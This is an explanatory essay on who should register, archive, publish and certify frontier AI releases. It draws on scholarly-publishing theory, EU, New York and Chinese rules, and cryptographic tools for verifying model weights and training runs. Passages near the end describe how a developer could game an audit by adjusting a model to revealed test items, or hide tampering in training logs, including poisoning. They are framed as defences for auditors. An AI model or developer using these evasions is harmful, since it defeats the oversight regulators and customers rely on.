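# Who should register, archive, publish and certify frontier AI releases

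## The four functions in scholarly publishing and in an AI release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, and only a handful of companies can afford to train one. Releasing a model means making it available outside the team that built it, and a release can involve four functions. Registration means making a dated record that the model exists and who is responsible for it. Archiving means keeping the model's files intact for years. Dissemination means publishing documents that let outsiders find out what the model is and how it did in tests. Certification means a named body formally stating that the model or its developer meets a safety standard. Today the developer does most of this itself, and governments take part unevenly and partly in secret.

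The four functions come from the study of scholarly publishing, where researchers and librarians have argued for decades about how many of them a journal has to perform. Nobody seems to have published a proposal that applies all four to AI. The closest is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its three functions are standards, assurance and transparency. Assurance overlaps heavily with certification, and transparency overlaps partly with registration and dissemination. None of the three covers archiving a model's files.

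### One journal, then many services

Hans Roosendaal and Peter Geurts argued in 1997 that every system of scientific communication must fulfil four functions, whatever technology it uses. Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues define them in *Rethinking Scholarly Communication* (2004). Registration lets a scholar claim to have found something first, certification establishes that the claim is valid, awareness lets other scholars keep up with new claims, and archiving preserves the record. In *Future of scholarly publishing and scholarly communication* (2019), Guédon, Kramer and colleagues trace these functions to 1665, when Henry Oldenburg and Robert Boyle were setting up the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society. They call awareness "dissemination", which better describes what an AI developer does.

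Scholars disagree about the number of functions. Van de Sompel and colleagues credit Roosendaal and Geurts with a fifth, rewarding, meaning the use of publication records to judge scholars. Yet Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, list only four. Priem and Hemminger (2012), in *Decoupling the scholarly journal*, fold registration into archiving, arguing that any proper archive will also establish when a paper came in. That argument does not carry over to AI, because a regulator may want to know about a training run before there is a finished model to archive, and a company can store a model for years without telling anyone the date.

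A printed journal performed nearly all of the four functions. The publisher recorded the date each manuscript arrived, which settled priority. It sent the manuscript to reviewers, printed the papers that passed, and distributed the issues. Libraries archived the issues by keeping them on their shelves. Van de Sompel and colleagues point out that archiving was the only function in the paper system that many parties performed at once, since libraries all over the world held the same volumes. Priem and Hemminger counted around 25,000 journals, each performing all four functions more or less alone.

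The internet made it possible for different organisations to carry out the four functions. arXiv, a server where physicists and others have posted papers since 1991, gives each paper a date and makes it free to read, but it does not organise peer review. Established scientists vouch for new submitters, and volunteers do some light filtering. *Eprints and the Open Archives Initiative*, an early account of such servers, describes this as "almost no certification" but says arXiv still transformed communication in parts of physics. Many arXiv papers later go through review at an ordinary journal, so one body registers the work and another certifies it. Physics journals typically give their digital files to national libraries for archiving. Van de Sompel and Treloar, in *A Perspective on Archiving the Scholarly Web*, also list Portico and CLOCKSS, two services that preserve journals.

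Overlay journals take the division of functions furthest. They review papers that already sit on a server such as arXiv and publish links to the ones they accept, so they certify papers without storing them. Priem and Hemminger listed six early overlay journals and found that all but one had gone back to ordinary publishing. They could only guess at the reason, and their first guess was that the available software suited ordinary journals better. By 2019 Guédon and colleagues saw a growing number of overlay journals, including the arXiv-based *Discrete Analysis*. So a body that only certifies can survive, though the idea took a couple of decades to catch on.

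Roosendaal and colleagues thought that registration and archiving were easy to hand to outsiders, but certification worried them more. If universities took over publishing from the publishers, they argued, neither the author nor the author's university should choose the reviewer, so certification would need a partner independent of the universities. They were also sceptical of a separate office that would judge papers, because in their view review is a negotiation between an author and a scientific community, and there is no absolute standard for an office to apply. Choosing the reviewer is as awkward for an AI developer as for a university, and it is far from clear that AI safety has settled standards that an outside office could apply.

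### What an AI release consists of

During a training run, a company's computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given the right software and hardware. The computation in a run can be measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. ARI would cover developers that have started or finished a run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A run leaves behind logs, intermediate copies of the weights and a final set. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

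The company usually trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, which typically produces several candidates. Staff test these and record the results in internal reports. Employees may already be using one of the candidates for their own work, which is internal deployment and does not count as a release. ARI wants federal rules to cover internal deployment as well, because models can cross dangerous capability thresholds there before the public sees them.

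Before launching a public service, engineers build software around the weights: standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, filters that block some requests and answers, tools for searching the web or running code, and limits on what each class of customer may do. Customers use the model and this software as one system. At launch, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Engineers keep changing the software after launch, often without changing the weights. Some companies publish the weights instead of running a service, so each user supplies the surrounding software and can leave out the filters.

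An AI release produces a set of weights, the software around them, training logs, test results (most of them unpublished) and a system card. Who looks after these now?

The developer mostly handles registration. Its own log is the first dated record of a training run, and outsiders tend to learn of a model when the developer announces it, although some governments have taken early steps towards registries of models. The developer also archives the model. It holds copies of the weights, as do the computing firms that host its service, and if the weights are public, so does anyone who downloads them.

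The developer also writes the system card and decides what goes into it. Government testers could be a second source of published information, as they were for a while in the United States. AmericaTeVe's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, which carries Associated Press reporting, describes the US testing centre, a Commerce Department division now known as CAISSI. The centre has no permanent head, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

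Certification in the strict sense barely exists, because the developer normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for stricter rules. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026), each pointed to their company's voluntary decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. Those pauses may well have been right, but the developers chose them. Outside testers also depend on developers' goodwill for access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get access to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

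### Testing, auditing, certifying, accrediting, permitting

People use these words loosely, and a company can benefit much from that. "Independent experts tested our model" sounds as if the model passed, but a company could truthfully say it even if the model had failed.

An evaluation is a test that provides evidence of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a practice computer network. Car crash tests, which the Associated Press report also uses as a comparison, are a familiar equivalent. The US road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and measures the damage. The agency also sets the standard for how much damage is acceptable, but that is a separate act from measuring it.

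An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. ARI wants auditors to examine both the model and the company, because each check can catch what the other misses. Auditors testing a model may find that it crossed a danger threshold and that the developer did nothing about it, while those inspecting the company may find that it never ran the tests it had promised. ARI considers whether a developer follows its own published safety framework a technical question that private auditors could eventually answer. A developer with a weak framework could pass every audit of that kind. ARI treats whether the framework is good enough as a matter of public policy, and would never let the government delegate that decision.

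Certification is a formal statement by a named body that a model or developer meets a stated standard. It normally rests on evaluations and audits, but somebody has to compare that evidence with the standard and sign the conclusion. In scholarly publishing, a university certifies a thesis by awarding the degree, separately from any publication. *Eprints and the Open Archives Initiative* recommends that the catalogue entry include the university's name, since the worth of the certificate depends on who gave it. The worth of a safety certificate depends on its issuer in the same way.

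Accreditation is official recognition that a body is competent and independent enough to audit or certify. Under ARI's plan, the government would accredit private verifiers only once enough capable ones exist. ARI judges that there is no healthy market of them today, so government examiners would have to do all the work at first.

Legal authorisation is permission from a public authority, which may or may not depend on a certificate. In June 2026 OpenAI said that it was restricting the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. In August the White House settled a framework for testing frontier models, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing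 AI models remains hidden* describes as voluntary and unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or who has seen the text. ARI complains more bluntly that the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified.

An approval under this arrangement is not a certificate, because there is no standard that a customer or a foreign government can read and know the model has met. The approval shows only that officials were willing to let the release go ahead. They may have had excellent technical reasons, but outsiders cannot check them.

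### Where the comparison fails

Scholars submit papers for registration without any law requiring it, because priority brings them credit. Roosendaal and colleagues class registration and certification as author functions because they serve the person who did the work. An AI developer, by contrast, would register a training run mainly so that others could oversee it. The record might alert competitors, and it would certainly give a regulator something to ask about. Developers are therefore likely to register late, vaguely or not at all unless something makes them. Van de Sompel and Treloar describe how journals refuse papers on newly determined protein structures unless the author has an identifier from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of such structures, so authors register their structures in order to publish. A government could borrow this approach by making permission to release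 a model depend on registration.

A published paper is also public, so any reader can check the reviewers' work, and readers do catch errors that reviewers missed. Frontier weights are often secret, both for commercial reasons and because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Secrecy undermines the old archiving strategy of keeping copies in many libraries, because each extra copy of the weights protects against loss but also adds an opportunity for theft.

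Another difference is that a printed article stays as it was on the day of publication, while the service that customers use under one model name may change from month to month. This difference is smaller than it looks, because scholarship has moved online and now has the same problem. Van de Sompel and Treloar describe an archived weather page for Varina, Iowa, dated 9 October 2004. The Internet Archive had assembled it from pieces saved between 20 days before that date and nine months after it, and the page had never existed in that form. Weights from March, a system card from April and filters from June would make a similar composite, and a test result attached to it would describe a system that nobody ever ran. A digest, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if any bit of the file changes, can identify the exact weights, but it does not cover the filters unless somebody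 computes one for them too.

Van de Sompel and Treloar also distinguish recording from archiving, using the example of GitHub, a website where programmers store code. GitHub keeps every version with an accurate time stamp, but its terms of service let it shut down at any time without notice. A developer's internal store of weights has the same weakness unless the company binds itself to keep them.

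Scholarly publishing and AI releases differ most in the purpose of certification. Roosendaal and colleagues, following the philosopher Karl Popper, hold that peer review marks a claim as worth further criticism but does not guarantee that it is true. If reviewers pass a bad paper, other scholars can criticize it afterwards, and in most fields the harm in the meantime is modest. A safety certificate has to support a decision to expose people to a risk. Criticism after release still helps if the developer can switch the service off, but it comes too late for published weights because the developer cannot recall the copies.

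## Registering a training run

Before a frontier training run begins, the developer has to book the chips, gather the data and choose the size of the model. It therefore knows roughly what is coming long before it has anything to release, and registration makes it share that knowledge. A dated entry in a register does not itself make a model safer, but outsiders have to know that a model exists before they can ask whether the company kept the weights, documented them or let anyone check them.

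Two proposals describe how a register might work. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) is a short commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) is longer. They agree on a lot, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because Gillian Hadfield is an author of both and her two co-authors on the first collaborated on the second. Hadfield had also been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018.

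Hadfield and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, argue that officials know about large models only what companies choose to disclose. They think it is not democratically legitimate for executives alone to know the rest, however well they mean. McKernon and colleagues add that registers are ordinary in other industries. For example, companies register so that a named agent can receive a lawsuit, and makers and importers of chemicals in the EU register every substance they handle above one tonne a year.

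Neither proposal would require developers to get a licence. McKernon and colleagues argue that licences suit mature industries, where people understand the risks and know which precautions work, and that a register would help governments reach that point with AI. They deny that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they list licensing, restricted access and compulsory off-switches among the measures it could later support, so a sceptical developer has some reason to doubt them.

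### What triggers a filing

Ideally, the duty to register would depend on what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a threshold that combined size with capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A year later, McKernon and colleagues judged capability tests too immature to be the basis for a legal duty. They instead chose quantities that a developer can count: the number of parameters (the individual weights), the computation used in training, and the amount of training data in tokens (words or pieces of words). They would have set the thresholds just above the models of September 2024, so that the next generation would have to be registered but the existing one would not. They also worried about specialised models in fields such as biotechnology, which can be dangerous even below all of these thresholds.

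Legislators in Europe and New York set thresholds based on training computation. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). The threshold in New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is 10²⁶ FLOP. California uses the same figure, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

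A developer can work out in advance where a planned run will fall. The usual rule of thumb for a language model is six FLOP per active parameter per token: about two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Active parameters are the ones that the model uses on any given token, which in many designs is only a fraction of the total. Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

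6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost five times the European threshold, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission, but it is less than half of New York's, so the resulting model would not count as a frontier model there.

A model with 400 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs exactly the same amount of computation. A threshold of 300 billion parameters would cover this second model but miss the first, which is one reason to track the three quantities separately, as McKernon and colleagues recommend. Computation is probably the best single measure, but it becomes less reliable over time. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to correspond to a higher level of capability than it did when legislators chose it.

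It is also unclear where a run ends. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the New York total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes made after the original training. Suppose the developer in the example later spends another 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score. The model's total is now 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes it a frontier model, although neither stage would have crossed the threshold alone. The developer therefore has to keep a running total for each model, and a regulator who looks only for single large runs will miss some frontier models.

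New York adds a revenue test. Only a "large frontier developer" has to register, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP without registering. If its revenue passed $500 million in March, it would not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

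China uses a different trigger. McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the duty to file covers algorithms that generate new content, or that have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The main purpose is to manage their effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. The trigger suits this purpose because a small chatbot with many users matters more to public opinion than a huge model that nobody outside the laboratory can reach. It is poorly suited to addressing risks inside the laboratory, where the huge model matters more.

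### Before, during or after training

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before deploying it to the public. Hadfield and colleagues begin by asking who is training the most advanced models, but their proposed ban covers deploying or using an unregistered model. Under either rule, a company could finish a model and tell nobody until launch, though staff who used it in the meantime might be breaking the law under Hadfield and colleagues' rule. ARI's proposed rules on internal deployment target the same gap. China set an even later deadline of ten days after publication.

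The European duty can begin much earlier. Under the wording in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

Suppose the developer's chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, as 100,000 chips would if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 250,000 seconds, a little under three days, and ends at 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after 1.2 million seconds, a little under 14 days. If the notice period started only at the crossing, the notice would be due on about day 17, three days after the run ended.

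The foreseeability wording is meant to prevent this, and in the example it should. The developer chose the number of parameters and tokens before training started, and could work out the total compute with one multiplication. If managers approved the plan 30 days before the start, the two-week deadline fell 16 days before it, so the Commission should learn of the model while it is still a plan.

A developer that would rather file late could argue that plans change, or that it may be weighing several designs of which only one crosses the threshold. It could also claim that nothing was "known" until the run began. On that reading, the notice would be due on day 14, a couple of hours after this particular run ends. The requirement to notify without delay should rule out such timing, but a company's lawyers and the Commission could disagree for some time about how much delay is too much. The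 problem is smaller for longer runs. A 90-day run at the same speed would also cross the threshold on day three, and a notice on day 17 would arrive with four fifths of the training still to come.

According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can send arguments against the classification along with its notice, so giving notice does not mean accepting the classification. A developer that thinks its model is harmless therefore has less excuse for not giving notice.

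On paper, New York's rule applies at the earliest stage. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a statement that large developers must file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement need not mention any model.

The best-known evidence on whether it matters that a record comes before the result is from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They divided the trials at 2000, around the time when researchers had to start registering such trials in a public database and declaring their primary outcome, the one measure they would use to judge the treatment. Of the 30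 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later.

The natural explanation is that researchers used to measure many things and emphasize whichever came out well, and that registration stopped them. Consistent with this, twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so many of them might have been presented as successes without a declared outcome.

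The study cannot prove that registration caused the fall from 57% to 8%. It compares one period with another, and registration arrived for practically all of these trials at about the same time, so there are no similar unregistered trials from the later period for comparison. Patients in the later trials also probably received better ordinary care, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few rival explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. Still, 55 trials are not many, and the fall seems too large for any single explanation to account for all of it.

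Registration in medicine seems to have helped because researchers declared beforehand how they would judge the result. An AI developer could do the same by recording, before training, which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what score would make it hold the model back. It could then not quietly drop a test that went badly. The EU's notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, and New York's statement has to show who owns the company. Neither would stop a developer from choosing its tests afterwards, so the heart trials provide very little support for these two laws.

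### Developer, model or run

People speak of "AI registration" as if it were one thing, but the existing rules register different things.

| Rule or proposal | What it registers | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 | The developer | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Article 52 | The model | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of knowing that the model will meet it |
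| China, as of 2024 | The algorithm | Within ten days of publication |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with reports on training activities for some | Reports covered ongoing and planned activities |
| Hadfield and colleagues | The model | Before deployment or use |
| McKernon and colleagues | The model, grouped into families | Before public deployment |

The New York rule is section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The disclosure statement gives the developer's name and any other names it trades under, its main address and its offices in the state, and three people officials can contact. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement also lists everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the preceding five years. For a company with a publicly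 traded parent, the threshold is 50%, so in most cases there will be no owners to list.

None of these items identifies a model, let alone a training run. Once a developer has filed, it can start more runs without changing its statement. It must renew the statement every two years, after a material change to the information, or when ownership of "the frontier model" changes. The last condition is odd, because an official who had only the statement could not tell which model had changed hands. The office that runs the register can fix this, since section 1428 also requires "all the information required by the office".

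New York has opened registration, although the duty to register has not yet begun. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state launched its portal on 10 November 2026 and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027. From January, DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will also receive reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers will send it quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. DIGIT will not learn about individual models from the register, but it may well learn about them from these reports or from the public transparency reports that developers must issue at release.

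The EU's notice concerns a particular model and must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. In the worked example, this could be three numbers and a multiplication. Article 52(1) does not require the developer to give the run's dates, its location or the tests it plans. The AI Act has a separate register for high-risk systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, but McKernon and colleagues describe it as primarily a contact directory. By their account, the Chinese filing gives the provider's name, the field in which the algorithm operates and a self-assessment report, which is only slightly more information.

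President Biden's 2023 executive order is the closest any of these governments has come to registering training runs. It required developers to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model also had capabilities with both civilian and military uses, the developer would have had to report its ongoing and planned training, the security around that training, who owned the weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that no existing model had reached the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

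Their own proposal would require considerably more than any current law. Each entry would include the number of parameters, the computation used in training and afterwards, and the amount, type and origin of the data. It would also include a broad description of the model's design and the hardware, the security around it, the results of the developer's tests, and how the developer will monitor the model after launch. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. To limit the work, they could group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable members. This is sensible, but a customer may be using a less capable member, and a family entry does not identify the exact weights it describes.

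McKernon and colleagues call this minimal because a developer would mostly be reporting what it already knows. That is surely true of the numbers, but describing the origin of 40 trillion tokens would take more work, and a company facing copyright claims would probably want a lawyer to read every line.

### Who may read the record

Customers, journalists and foreign governments can check the entries in a public register, but competitors can read them too. If the developer in the example filed its 200 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens a month before training, a public entry would show its rivals the design and approximate timing of its next product. McKernon and colleagues also warn that details of training techniques could help somebody less careful build a similar model, and that news of a rival's progress could make companies race. A description of the security around a model could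 also help someone steal it.

Both proposals therefore keep most of the entry confidential. Hadfield and colleagues proposed that a secure government office hold the entry, perhaps in the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy, under a duty to protect trade secrets. The developer would send only descriptions, not the model or its training data. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their plan with the draft AI Act of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

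The Act that the EU eventually passed is closer to their position. The developer notifies the Commission, and the public gets a list. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission must ensure that a list of the models with systemic risk is published and must keep it up to date, while respecting intellectual property and confidential business information. The provision sets no deadline for the first list. In New York, the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Since the companies large enough to file are mostly well known, the public will learn very little from this list, except perhaps that a particular company hasn't filed.

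Confidentiality is a particular problem for registration because a dated record is most useful if others can see the date. If only officials can read the register, only they can notice when an entry is late. Journals keep a manuscript confidential during review, then print the date they received it with the published paper. A government could similarly keep the notice of a training run secret and publish its date when the developer releases the model. Outsiders could then see how much warning officials had. Models that are never released would need another rule, such as publishing the date after a fixed number of years.

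### If the filing is missing or false

Section 1428 forbids a large developer to work with a frontier model in New York without a current statement, but the penalty is small. After notice and a hearing, the office may charge $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file or fails to correct false information. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The developer would still owe its share of the office's running costs, which the department divides among the large developers.

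Under the same Act, the state's Attorney General can seek larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. National Law Review lists missing safety documents, certain misleading statements and unreported incidents among the violations, and treats the daily charge for registration as a separate provision. It is uncertain how severely the state would penalize a company that only failed to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state may take action in such a case but that a spokesperson declined to explain how.

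The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if it learns of one that nobody has notified it about. It has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information, which the Commission's AI Office sent later that month. One set concerned safety and security, and the other concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The article mentions none about a missing notification. Developers risk a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

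Hadfield and colleagues proposed a much stronger sanction. Governments would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and the ban would cover every company, public body and individual that buys the service. Customers would therefore ask the developer for evidence of registration before signing a contract. A developer that did not register would have no legal customers, even if the government had not yet found it. Journals put similar pressure on researchers to submit entries to the Protein Data Bank.

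McKernon and colleagues keep the idea and make it the main means of enforcement, with fines as a backup. They specifically mention business customers, which seems an improvement, because under the Carnegie version a student could break the law by using the wrong chatbot. Their fines would be a percentage of annual turnover. Even a 1% fine would cost a company with $500 million in revenue $5 million, nearly fourteen times what New York can charge for a year of daily penalties.

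The rule about customers gives no leverage over a company that keeps its best model for its own research, and not much over people who download published weights and run them at home. It also requires customers to know that the model they are using is the one in the register. For large commercial services, though, it is probably the best idea in either proposal.

De-registration is harder to support. Hadfield and colleagues want it as the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure, and combined with a ban on using unregistered models, it would immediately take a product off the market. McKernon and colleagues define a licensing scheme partly by its power to remove products in this way, so the Carnegie register comes close to a licence whose only condition is honest disclosure. The penalty could also be too drastic to use. If hospitals and banks had built their systems on a model,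 officials might be unwilling to make it illegal over a false statement about training data, and a developer might reasonably bet on that. Suspending the registration of the developer's next model would hurt the company without cutting off people who already depend on the current one.

All of these penalties depend on somebody discovering the problem. Names and addresses are easy to verify, but a developer that wants to avoid the European threshold would understate its computation or say nothing, and the best evidence is in logs on its own machines. Outsiders can repeat the multiplication only if the developer has published the number of parameters and tokens. Hadfield and colleagues accept that mostly people who mean no harm will comply, but argue that registration helps by exposing the others to closer scrutiny. That is true only if officials can find out in some other way who is training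 large models. The United States checks reports from laboratories with dangerous pathogens by inspecting the laboratories and checking the backgrounds of key staff. Until cryptographic proof of what a developer trained becomes practical, an AI register would need something similar, with inspectors who can read the logs and compare them with the chip supplier's records.

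## Identifying the model that a record or certificate refers to

An inspector who compares training logs with a chip supplier's records can establish that a run took place, but still has to find out which model it produced. The model's name is not much help. Suppose a company registers a planned model in January, changes the design before training, and deposits the finished weights with an archive in March. In April it gives outside testers a version with some extra training. In June it launches a service on a compressed copy of that version, which is cheaper to run. If the company uses one product name throughout, that name refers to something different in the register, the archive, the test report and the service, even if nobody has lied.

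If one company registers, archives, publishes and certifies its own models, an engineer who is unsure which model a record refers to can usually find out by asking a colleague. Separate bodies doing this work need an identifier that each can check without taking the company's word for it.

### Digests, manifests and logs

The simplest identifier is a digest of the weight files, computed with a hash function such as SHA-256. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest. The archive and the tester can therefore check that they have the same model by comparing 64 characters instead of two terabytes of weights.

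A large model comes in many files. The developer can build a Merkle tree by computing a digest of each file, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until only one is left. With 1,024 files, the developer can prove that one file belongs to the model by sharing that file and ten digests, while keeping the other 1,023 files private.

Everyone has to agree on the file format first, because saving the same numbers in a different order changes the digest but not the model's behavior. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on a trusted registrar to check the model's declared structure, fix a standard encoding and publish an identifier before anyone sends the model a request. Their protocol offers no protection if the registrar registers the wrong model, so the registrar needs some technical competence as well as honesty.

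A digest can only show whether two files are identical. If one weight in a trillion changes, the new digest looks as unrelated to the old one as the digest of any other file. A digest of the weights also doesn't cover the software around them.

A manifest identifies the released system by listing the digest of the weights, the version of the software that runs them, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the filters and the tools. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the developer signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

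*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar record for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The timestamped and signed record links the submitted application, the cleaned-up text that the model received, the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the resulting score. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the agency used its declared rubric without revealing it to the applicant. A manifest for an AI release could protect a confidential filter in the same way.

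A developer could still sign two manifests and show one to the testers and the other to the regulator. Publishing manifests in an append-only log makes this harder. Each entry contains a digest of the entry before it, so a developer that wanted to backdate a manifest to March would have to replace every later entry, and anyone who had kept a recent digest would notice. Several outsiders must keep these digests and compare them, because otherwise whoever runs the log could show different versions to different people. The log could also supply the public date that a confidential register lacks, because an entry can be just the digest of a manifest that stays secret.

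### Committing to the weights before the test

A plain digest lets outsiders confirm a guess. Nobody could guess a trillion weights, but a rival might reconstruct a short system prompt, compute its digest and see that it matches. A filter setting that is either "on" or "off" is even easier to guess, because an outsider needs at most two attempts.

A cryptographic commitment solves this by mixing a long random number into the computation. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, say the commitment must be hiding, so that the published string reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the developer cannot feasibly find different weights that fit the same string.

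In an audit, the developer must commit to its weights and publish the string before the auditor reveals the test items. The developer then runs the model on those items and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced the results, which the auditor can check without seeing the weights. If the auditor reveals the items first, the developer can pick or adjust a model to suit them and commit to that one, which would make the proof practically worthless even though it is valid. In July 2026 Luck and colleagues reported that cryptographic certificates can fail when their assumptions do not match practice.

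The same commitment is useful after the audit, because a customer can ask for proof that an answer came from the weights that passed. If the developer has published the weights, they don't need to be hidden, so a digest is enough.

Committing to a large model takes some storage and computing time, but a company that has spent $100 million on training can afford both. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for commercial AI services, fixes the weights when the developer publishes the model, before anyone can demand a proof. It stores about 32 bytes of encoded data per parameter, or 64 with an optional addition. A model with a trillion parameters would need 32 or 64 terabytes on top of the two terabytes for its weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, making the commitment took between 124 and 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held, a trillion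 parameters would take 34 to 39 hours.

### Linking a model to its training run

A commitment to finished weights does not connect them to the training run that the developer registered. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a way to make that connection. They built their system for machine-learning research, where readers often have to trust an account of a training run that they could never afford to repeat, and regulators have much the same problem.

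Training consists of a long series of updates. In each one, the computers process a batch of data and adjust the weights slightly. They also keep an "optimizer state", a set of running figures that influences the next adjustment. Liu and Sharma's program runs beside the training software and writes a record of every update:

1. Before the update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
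2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It uses a digest of these records to decide whether to replay the update. If it does, it repeats the calculation and compares the results.
4. It signs the record, which includes a digest of the previous one, with a key that it uses only once.

The state after one update has to match the state before the next, so the developer cannot swap in different weights between updates. The developer also cannot cheat only on updates that won't be replayed, because the program decides whether to replay an update only after recording its result.

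Hashing billions of weights in full at every update would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the much smaller product. Some changes to the weights leave this product the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter many weights at once, which makes a spot check more likely to find it.

Suppose somebody later produces a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and says it came from the registered run. The verifier computes the checkpoint's fingerprint and looks for it in the chain. The verifier then recomputes a full digest that the program recorded when the developer saved the checkpoint, and compares a sample of individual weights. These checks require access to the checkpoint, so for a secret model the verifier would have to be an auditor or whoever holds the files. The developer does not have to reveal its training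 method. It can also leave some of its data undeclared, although the verifier can see that it has.

In the main tests, the program replayed 1% of updates. If a replay always exposes a bad update, the chance that *k* bad updates all escape is 0.99 to the power of *k*, which is 37% for 100 bad updates and less than 1% for 500. Liu and Sharma spread their tampering evenly across the run, and caught nearly all of it at the levels that other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model. A developer that managed to do all its cheating in one update would have a 99% chance of escaping.

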